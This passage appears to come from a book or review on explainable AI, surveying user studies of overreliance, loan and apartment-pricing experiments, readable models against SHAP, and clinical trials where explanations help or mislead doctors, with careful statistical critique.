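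Atf and Lewis discuss an experiment in which Ayoub and others explained a model's predictions about claims related to Covid-19. The explanations raised participants' trust in the predictions more when the claims were false than when they were true. If the model had correctly labelled a claim as false, trusting it was the right response. Without knowing whether the model was right, we can't tell whether this result supports Atf and Lewis's worry that explanations may lead people to rely on incorrect information.

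### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

Experts can also develop unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which data scientists did so, although they understood some of the mathematics behind the models. They also cite a case from Ghassemi and others of an interface that could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

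Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, looked at what happens when an explanation supports a wrong answer. Each of their 136 participants read eight short texts, with a question and an answer for each, and judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers didn't tell participants that four of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an explanation, which always supported the answer, even when the answer was wrong.

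Some explanations highlighted words in the text and others were written in sentences. The researchers said that an AI had produced everything, but people wrote or highlighted some of the explanations and gave the accompanying answers. Other explanations came from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to explain why a different language model's answer was correct. ChatGPT couldn't have known how that model worked. The table gives the share of answers that participants judged correctly. The highlighted and written explanations came with different sets of questions, so each has its own comparison group without explanations.

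| Explanation | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Highlights: none | 79.2% |
| Highlights: integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Highlights: layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Highlights: chosen by people | 71.9% |
| Highlights: the answer only | 71.7% |
| Sentences: none | 72.5% |
| Sentences: written by people | 76.7% |
| Sentences: written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Sentences: taken from the text | 67.5% |

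Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones. No type of explanation made a statistically significant difference to performance, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

On a five-point scale, participants rated highlights chosen by other people 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients, even though only the integrated gradients contained any information about a model. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of highlights that match the words they would have chosen themselves, and admit that they did the same when they inspected the heatmaps before the experiment. Participants were therefore probably judging the explanations by their plausibility. But trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups that saw highlights, so a more appealing explanation didn't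 clearly increase trust.

Among the people who saw explanations, those who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues conclude that good explanations can lower performance when they support wrong answers. This is plausible, but the experiment favoured suspicious people because half the answers were wrong. Somebody who accepted every answer would have scored 50%, but would score 95% with an AI that was right 95% of the time. Poor performance could also have caused the higher trust. Participants never learned which answers were wrong, so those who missed the errors had less reason to distrust the AI.

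### Confidence and loan decisions

In their essay, Atf and Lewis call the tendency to expect too much of technology "automation bias". An experiment on lending suggests that showing people a number that makes an AI look confident can encourage this bias. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to decide on eight loan applications. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its overall accuracy. Four of these groups also saw an explanation, in the form of similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

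The odds that people followed the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. For example, if they followed 60% of the low-confidence predictions, they would follow 84% of the high-confidence ones. People also reported less mental effort when the AI's confidence was high. But in these eight cases, confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI was right, and participants tended to reject right predictions with low confidence and accept wrong ones with high confidence. The software also stated an accuracy of 83%, the model's result on test data, but the AI was right on only 63% of the applications in the experiment. Cau and Spano chose the cases this way because the same thing can happen when a bank puts a model into use.

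Participants who saw explanations also ranked what had mattered to their decisions. The details of the application always came first. The explanation tied with the information about the AI when confidence was low and came last when confidence was high. People seem to have attended least to the explanation when they were most likely to follow the AI, although a ranking reflects only what people believe influenced them.

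Neither feature attributions nor counterfactuals improved accuracy by the standard Cau and Spano had set (p below 0.01), but counterfactuals did better in a further analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right. The published estimates suggest that counterfactuals helped almost entirely when the AI was wrong, which would mean that they reduced overreliance. People also found them harder to understand than feature attributions, so choosing the explanation that users find clearest might have meant choosing a less useful one. But the researchers hadn't planned the further analysis, and direct comparisons between the groups with AI help found no significant differences in accuracy.

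### Making people think first

If people accept advice because they haven't thought about the case, the software can make them think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision. For example, the software might make the officer wait before it shows an explanation, or ask for her own decision before it shows the AI's. People overrelied on the AI significantly less with these features than with explanations alone.

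However, forcing functions also made people follow fewer of the AI's right predictions, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people follow 90% of its right predictions and overrule 40% of its wrong ones. By the accuracy formula from the discussion of decisions, they are right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of cases. If a forced pause makes them overrule 60% of the wrong predictions but follow only 85% of the right ones, they are still right in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80% of cases, even though overreliance has fallen by a third, from 60% to 40%. The pause would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more damage than rejecting right advice, for example if a bad loan cost the bank ten times what it earns on a good one and most of the AI's errors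 were approvals of bad loans.

Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that if asking people to decide first improves their performance, this may be because they change their answers to agree with the AI, even when it is wrong, and not because they think more carefully.

People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing functions helped most among people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Cau and Spano, who didn't use forcing functions, found no difference in accuracy between people with high and low scores.

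### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or do the task herself. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task, and make little difference otherwise.

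The researchers tested this with 731 people in five maze experiments. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was right. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The path made no clear difference to overreliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). It reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 by 50), which took much more effort to solve alone. It also made people more accurate, although the researchers hadn't planned to test that.

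In the next experiment, people saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", next to the maze. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace the steps themselves. They relied on wrong answers more than people who saw the drawing, and about as much as people who had no explanation. This is strong evidence that effort mattered. It also suggests that an explanation doesn't automatically raise trust, since the list didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

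The researchers then made the errors obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. This result comes from only about 45 decisions, because 15 people saw this version and the AI was wrong on about three mazes for each of them. But it suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

A larger bonus also reduced overreliance in a fourth experiment, in which 114 people did some mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and other mazes for 50 cents. Experiments in which people have little to lose may therefore exaggerate how much professionals would overrely on AI. Jacovi and colleagues say trust exists only when the user believes she is taking a risk, so asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task doesn't measure trust in this sense.

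The researchers designed the experiments to change reliance without changing trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", didn't state its accuracy, and gave no feedback during the main task. A bank may likewise be able to reduce overreliance without first correcting what its officers believe about the model.

Errors in an explanation of a loan decision are not as obvious as a path drawn through a wall, but the bank can still make some of the facts easier to check. If the software linked each late payment to its date and the applicant's employment record, the officer could see within seconds that all three came when the applicant's employer had stopped paying its staff.

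### Learning when the AI is right

People can also learn when to trust an AI by finding out whether its predictions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included groups that received outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each decision.

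The table compares people using an explained AI with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. A positive g means the combination did better.

| Explained AI | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, the combination clearly did worse. With feedback it may have done better, but the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between results with and without feedback is 0.60, with an interval of 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

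This pattern makes sense if feedback and explanations each supply a different part of what people need to know. Feedback alone would show Tom how often the model is wrong about self-employed applicants, while an explanation alone would show him that a prediction depended mainly on years in the current job. With both, he could notice that predictions that depend mainly on years in the job tend to fail, and so separate right predictions from wrong ones, which is the ability Jacovi and colleagues describe.

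The evidence for this is tentative, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those who received it may have differed in other ways. The analysis also measured performance, not trust. And feedback doesn't always make explanations useful. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment learned the correct answer after every decision, but written explanations still didn't make them more accurate.

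Since feedback on new loans comes too slowly, the bank could train its officers on past ones. They would see an old application with the model's prediction and explanation, make a decision, and then learn whether the borrower had repaid. But they would learn much less from these records about when to trust the model on the kinds of applicants the bank has always refused.

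## Experiments comparing readable models, explained black boxes and the timing of explanations

In Broward County, CORELS's three rules predicted new charges about as well as COMPAS did. When two models are equally accurate, one argument for the readable one is that users will understand it better and so know when to follow it. Researchers have tested this by showing people different models, or different views of the same model.

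### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the bank gives some loan officers a rule list and others a neural network with SHAP charts, and the officers with the rule list make better decisions. The rules may be easier to understand, or the rule list may have been right more often. To tell which, the bank has to give both groups the same applications and predictions. It also needs a group that sees only the predictions.

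A rule list and a network rarely agree on every applicant. The bank could use only the applications on which they agree, but those may not be typical. Or it could give all users the same readable model and hide the formula from some, which makes the model a black box for them.

### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that hid the formula in this way, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The model used either two of these facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The first experiment,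 with 1,250 people, also had a group with no model.

For each apartment, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version (p = 0.5), although the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They reported slightly more trust in the model, rating their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

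The formula was flawed because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. At $1,000 per square foot, an extra bathroom counted as much as 350 square feet of floor. To see whether people would correct for this, the researchers ended the test with two unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other with three.

People who could see the $350,000 stayed closer to the model's high price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't see the formula (p = 0.003), even though seeing it should have given them an advantage. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, produced much the same pattern.

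### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suggest that people who are busy reading a formula pay less attention to the apartment, and so don't notice that it has more bathrooms than bedrooms. Some unplanned analysis of the first two experiments supports this. People who saw the full eight-feature formula, and so had the most to read, made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

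weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a human expert instead of a model also made no significant difference.

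This time, seeing the formula didn't make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may have noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates, but a change to the screen may also explain the result. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed a high price for the odd apartment, which may have pulled their estimate up, while the others had often guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout.

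The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, so the guessing step can't fully explain this effect. With the message, estimates improved, and people who could and couldn't see the formula no longer differed significantly (p = 0.996 for one unusual apartment and 0.10 for the other).

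These results fit the overload theory but don't prove it. A formula with two features is short, and it may instead have given people a reason to accept the price, since "three bathrooms at $350,000 each" sounds like an argument. A warning about the layout would weaken that argument as well as direct people's attention. The researchers could distinguish between the two possibilities by showing another group irrelevant text of the same length beside the hidden model's prediction.

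The visible formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They note that such detailed analysis would have been harder with a black box. They had time to study the formula, while participants had to price one apartment after another, so a readable model may be more useful to a bank's auditors than to its loan officers. The researchers suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it and warning users about unusual cases.

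### Readable models against SHAP

Unlike the apartment experiments, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested post-hoc explanations. It compared readable models with black boxes shown with or without SHAP charts. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education workers used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real-estate workers used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one black box and one readable model, which was either a linear formula or a decision tree. Everyone also received an overview of which features most influenced the model's predictions.

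For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature most important to it overall. Their performance did not differ significantly between readable models and black boxes on either task. In education, they were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP, while in housing they were best with the black box with SHAP. They were worst at naming the most important feature when the model was a decision tree. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the overview they had just read showed a different one as most important.

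Bell's team also suspect information overload. Participants reported being confused roughly a third of the time, and confused education workers were much worse at anticipating the output, except with the unexplained black box. That exception rests on only 14 people. Some participants may also have reported confusion because they found the task hard. The paper is inconsistent about whether readable models were more confusing, since its results section reports a significant difference but its discussion reports none.

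The comparison wasn't entirely fair because the models didn't make identical predictions, so one model's result for a given student may have been easier to anticipate than another's. The feature question also asked about the model in general while showing a particular case, and some people answered about the case. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people understood the models equally well.

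No one in Bell's experiments had to decide which students to help or which houses to inspect, either. This matters because in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were no better than others at deciding when to follow it.

Bell's figures also show that two models can be about equally accurate by one measure but not by another. The best black box classified 89% of the houses correctly and the best readable model 88%. But the models were meant to help tax assessors who could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, the best black box's positive predictions were right 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the best readable model, so assessors using the readable model would waste more inspections.

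### Eight versions of the same advice

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more kinds of explanation. The 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, while a virtual agent suggested answers. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. One randomly chosen group saw only the suggestions. The other seven groups each also saw one kind of explanation, such as a decision tree with three true-or-false checks, scores for each feature, a counterfactual, similar cases, or a probability for each answer.

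The eight groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, in how often they followed right or wrong suggestions, or in how much they said they trusted the agent. The average trust score was 61.0 with the decision tree and 63.1 with no explanation. Because each group had only about 36 people, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

Participants also rated how understandable and useful the explanations were, and those who gave higher ratings trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56). Silva's team conclude that a more explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy, although their randomised comparison doesn't support this. Counterfactuals were rated significantly higher than probabilities (177 against 145), but the people who saw them didn't trust the agent significantly more. As in the pooled trust research, the correlation may only mean that some people rate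 everything highly.

The researchers wrote all the explanations in this experiment themselves, including the decision tree, so they were comparing formats rather than working models. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) likewise had 199 people use different interfaces to understand a single university admissions algorithm. Such experiments can help designers choose a display, but they don't show whether a bank should replace its black box with a readable model.

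Of these experiments, only Bell's compares readable models with explained black boxes, and none combines that comparison with identical predictions and real decisions. The bank could run part of the missing experiment with a single rule list. One group of loan officers would see the rules, another would see SHAP values calculated from the same rules, and a third would see only the predictions. This would show which presentation leads to better decisions, but it wouldn't test Rudin's main worry, that a post-hoc explanation misdescribes a complicated network. To test that, the bank would need a network and a readable model that make the same predictions on the chosen cases, including some that both get wrong.

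### Explaining early or late

The bank also has to decide when its officers should see an explanation, whatever kind of model it uses. *When to Explain?* (2024) tested the timing with 303 people, who used either a biased or an unbiased AI. Its "pre-explanations" and "post-explanations" differ in when people see them. Pre-explanations seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and post-explanations when it wasn't. People who received both tended to feel that their trust was better matched to the system, whether or not the AI was biased, although there were concerns about repetition.

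These results are about how people perceived their own trust. Tom, the officer who expected 80% accuracy from a model that was right half the time, might also have said that his trust was well matched. The advice is hard to apply, because a bank that knew its model was biased would try to fix it before deciding when to explain it. If the bank doesn't know, the findings favour showing both.

A readable model can also affect people before they see its prediction for a new case. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. People who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave initial estimates closer to the prediction, probably because they had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot add to the price. This could help them with ordinary apartments,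 but they may also repeat a flaw they learned from the model, so asking people to decide first doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change is to leave out the recommendation. Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI", which Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*. The user picks a possible answer, and the software provides evidence for and against it. A loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay could ask for this evidence and see the applicant's steady income next to three late payments. The officer could then do the same for the possibility of default. This prevents the officer from accepting a recommendation unchecked, but it requires more work and leaves the final judgement to the officer even when the model would have made a better one.

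Abbaspour Onari and colleagues tested a loose version of this idea with 360 people, who had to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. During training on five mushrooms, everyone saw the model's probabilities and a SHAP chart. People in the evaluative group could also change a mushroom's features and see how the probabilities and chart changed. Everyone then got 20 new mushrooms and, without seeing any AI output, either classified each one themselves or left the decision to the AI, which was right about 80% of the time. They earned 15 points for a right answer and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

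Being able to change the features had no significant effect on people's satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.42), their stated trust after training (p = 0.28), or how often they handed over decisions (p = 0.13). The researchers say the evaluative group made fewer wrong decisions, but they don't report a statistical test of that difference.

Participants in both groups would have scored higher if they had delegated far more decisions to the AI. They kept 65% of the decisions and got 44.8% of those wrong, while the AI got 19.7% of its decisions wrong. At these error rates, and with the 25-point penalty, participants lost an average of about 3 points for each decision they kept and gained about 7 for each one they delegated. Nearly nine in ten had said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. By contrast, the German estate agents who saw SHAP charts became better at recognising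 which apartments to delegate, perhaps because they had some expertise to compare with the model's.

The experiment is only a partial test of evaluative AI. Showing people a 90% probability that a mushroom is poisonous is in effect a recommendation. The software also didn't collect the evidence for and against each answer, so people had to find it by changing the features themselves. The explanations were missing from the final 20 decisions, so the experiment measured what people had learned from five examples, not whether seeing evidence on both sides helps them while they decide.

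## Whether a useful explanation has to be true

Some researchers take a pragmatic view and judge explanations by how useful they are. A factory worker can use a heatmap on a picture of a circuit board to see where a component is missing, without needing to know at that moment how the network found the spot. On this view, if a heatmap helps a doctor find more cancers, it matters much less whether it correctly describes the network.

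### Explanations as tools

The argument has three premises:

1. People show explanations in order to achieve something, such as finding a higher share of cancers.
2. An experiment can measure whether an explanation achieves this, even if nobody knows how the model works.
3. If a false explanation and a true one led to the same results, the true one would have no extra value for that purpose.

It follows that a hospital should use whichever explanation gives the best measured results, whether or not it is faithful. Guo and colleagues come close to this view. They judge explanations by the decisions they lead to, and write that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

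London makes a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use both drugs because the drugs work. London adds that plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. He concludes that doctors should demand evidence that an AI system is accurate for a particular use, rather than an explanation of it.

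London's examples support using a model that nobody can explain, but not explaining it falsely. If the leaflet in a packet of aspirin described the wrong mechanism, the tablet would still work. But a false explanation of an AI's advice can change what the doctor does with that advice, so somebody has to test doctors using the model together with the explanation, as well as testing the model alone.

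Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) use similar reasoning against explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. If testing is what justifies using a model, an explanation for a single patient adds no justification. They describe a heatmap that marks part of a chest X-ray as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis. The marked area may include cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart and some texture in the image. The doctor can't tell which of these the network used, and she is likely to assume it used whatever she would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead, and see explanation methods as more useful to developers and auditors who study a model as a whole.

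This is a good reply to anyone who treats a heatmap as reassurance about one patient, but it is weaker against the pragmatic view, because a hospital can test both the model and the heatmap. In a test by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists had higher balanced accuracy with heatmaps than without.

An explanation can misdescribe how an AI reached its diagnosis and still be accurate about the patient. Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the explanation mentions the lesion's irregular border. Even if the network ignored the border, the doctor can look to see whether it is irregular. If it is, it may be good evidence for the diagnosis.

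### Helping most patients and harming some

The pragmatic view is harder to defend when an explanation helps on average but harms one group. Suppose a network classifies skin lesions mainly by their contrast with the surrounding skin, which works well on light skin but badly on dark skin. The software shows doctors a false explanation, which is that the network uses the lesion's border. Many borders look somewhat irregular, so doctors who read the explanation agree with the AI more often.

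In a trial with 1,000 patients, 900 have light skin and 100 have dark skin. Without the explanation, doctors diagnose 80% of each group correctly. With it, they correctly diagnose 86% of the patients with light skin and 60% of those with dark skin.

| Patients | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin (900) | 720 | 774 |
| Dark skin (100) | 80 | 60 |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 834 |

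The hospital would see an overall gain of 3.4 percentage points and might adopt the explanation. A supporter of the pragmatic view can reply that the hospital should compare results by skin tone instead. It could then show the explanation only for light-skinned patients and get 774 + 80 = 854 diagnoses right. The false explanation would still be useful, and nobody would be worse off.

This reply works only if the hospital thinks of comparing skin tones and has enough patients of each skin tone. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 190 pairs of facts and 760 groups defined by two facts, many of them too small to test. With a true explanation, the doctors would have known that the network relied on contrast, which is a strong hint to check dark skin first. They might also have known to test again after buying a new camera. A true explanation can therefore be valuable even to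 someone who cares only about results, because it helps predict where a measured benefit will disappear.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper on skin images mentioned earlier, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an explanation's benefit depends on the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

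GPT-4V explained a different network's prediction, so its text could give reasons for the diagnosis but not show how the network had reached it. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgement without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
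| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text had the largest average benefit (last column), but its effect depended on whether the AI was right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the text would help only where the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). For a group of patients on whom the AI was right only half the time, the bare prediction would lower accuracy by 3.0 points, and the prediction with the text would lower it by 3.9.

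No such group appeared in the experiment. Xu and colleagues had trained the network to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and AI help reduced the gap in people's accuracy between the two. The four displays did not differ significantly in overall benefit, but the extra harm from the text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The text explanations seem to have worked partly by persuading people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, poorly rated texts helped laypeople more than poorly rated heatmaps or sets of similar images. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical, in line with that diagnosis, and a reader without medical training had little chance of noticing the mistake.

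### Diagnosis

Doctors know more than laypeople about what a lesion should look like, so they might use the true parts of an explanation and ignore the rest. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each image. Their accuracy was 11.5% without AI, and AI help raised it by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction helped them most and GPT-4V's text least, the reverse of the laypeople's results. This difference too could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

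Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a lesion anyway, a wrong suggestion can't lower her score, even if she believes it. The physicians' accuracy in this task therefore isn't good evidence that expertise protected them, although the researchers interpret it that way. Expertise may well protect physicians, which would be consistent with results from 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more on the same task.

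*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the experiment covered 13 US states, and each clinician read nine case descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

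The researchers deliberately biased the model behind some of the predictions, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-rays. For the biased model, they highlighted areas with no bearing on the disease, so an attentive clinician could have used them to catch the error. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and the table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

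| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered about two of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians heatmaps that accurately revealed the model's bias, but most clinicians apparently missed it. A true explanation is not useful to a reader who doesn't understand what it reveals. The bias was strong and artificial, so real models may do less damage, but their faults may also be harder to see.

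In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 87 optometrists decided whether to refer patients to a specialist for glaucoma. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Explanations didn't help more than the AI's recommendations alone. Post-hoc explanations increased overreliance on wrong recommendations, and both types of explanation tested drew the optometrists' decisions closer to the AI's.

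Explanations can also take up time. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how they affect ophthalmologists' efficiency as well as their accuracy. The pragmatic view has to account for this time. If an explanation raises accuracy slightly but means a doctor sees fewer patients, more cancers may go unnoticed overall.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's suggestions, then its probability for each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally a more detailed map. Every clinician followed this order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later stages. Stress was higher when the system added the tumour's location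 than when it showed only a suggestion.

The abstract reports that high AI confidence substantially increased trust and led clinicians to make more mistakes, but the measured increase in trust was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The claim about mistakes may come from a misprint. The published table lists a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020), but a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). If both p-values were right, the margin of error would be about 30 times as large for low confidence as for high confidence, yet the two margins are almost equal in the table's other three comparisons. Swapping the two p-values removes the discrepancy. If they were printed the wrong way round, clinicians did worse when the AI was unsure, probably because those images were harder, and there is no good evidence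 that the AI's confidence misled them.

Some results are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that marks the relevant part of a lesion and describes it in words dermatologists use. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. A follow-up that tracked dermatologists' eye movements, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that these explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. These results fit the idea that an explanation helps a diagnosis most when it makes a claim about the patient that an expert can check.

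To find out whether the content of an explanation matters, researchers can replace it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. Physicians chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw an explanation as well. Without telling the physicians, the researchers shuffled the explanations in ten cases so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution. If physicians choose equally good doses with real and shuffled explanations, the content isn't helping them. With only ten shuffled cases, the test could detect only a large difference. The researchers also scored the explanations on a mix of dose accuracy and physicians' confidence, so an explanation could score well partly because it made physicians more confident.

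Random highlights gave most of the benefit of real ones in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. If they work by making people agree with the AI more, they help only as long as the AI performs better than the people. A strict pragmatist would accept random highlights if they worked, but a designer could get the same benefit more honestly by telling users how accurate the AI is.

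Clinicians may not ask for faithfulness. *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts* reports interviews with 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care, who valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable. Unlike faithfulness, these are qualities a clinician can judge from the screen.

A measured benefit may therefore be enough for diagnosis, but only if it comes from a rigorous trial. The trial should compare the same AI with and without the explanation, include cases where the AI is wrong, and report results for the groups most likely to differ. It should be repeated when the hospital changes the model. So far, few explanations have shown a benefit even in the basic comparison with the same AI without an explanation.

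### Finding faults in a model

A developer looking for faults wants to know what the model does, so an explanation that is true only of the patient is no use to her. Suppose an X-ray network relies on a printed word, as the one that picked up on "portable" did, but the heatmap highlights the lungs. She will then release a faulty network. Researchers call such a word a spurious cue because it goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

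In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well post-hoc explanations reveal such cues. They planted a cue in training images, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, so that it always appeared with one class, and confirmed that the trained network relied on it. They examined feature attributions, methods that test for a named concept, and methods that rank the training images by their influence on a prediction.

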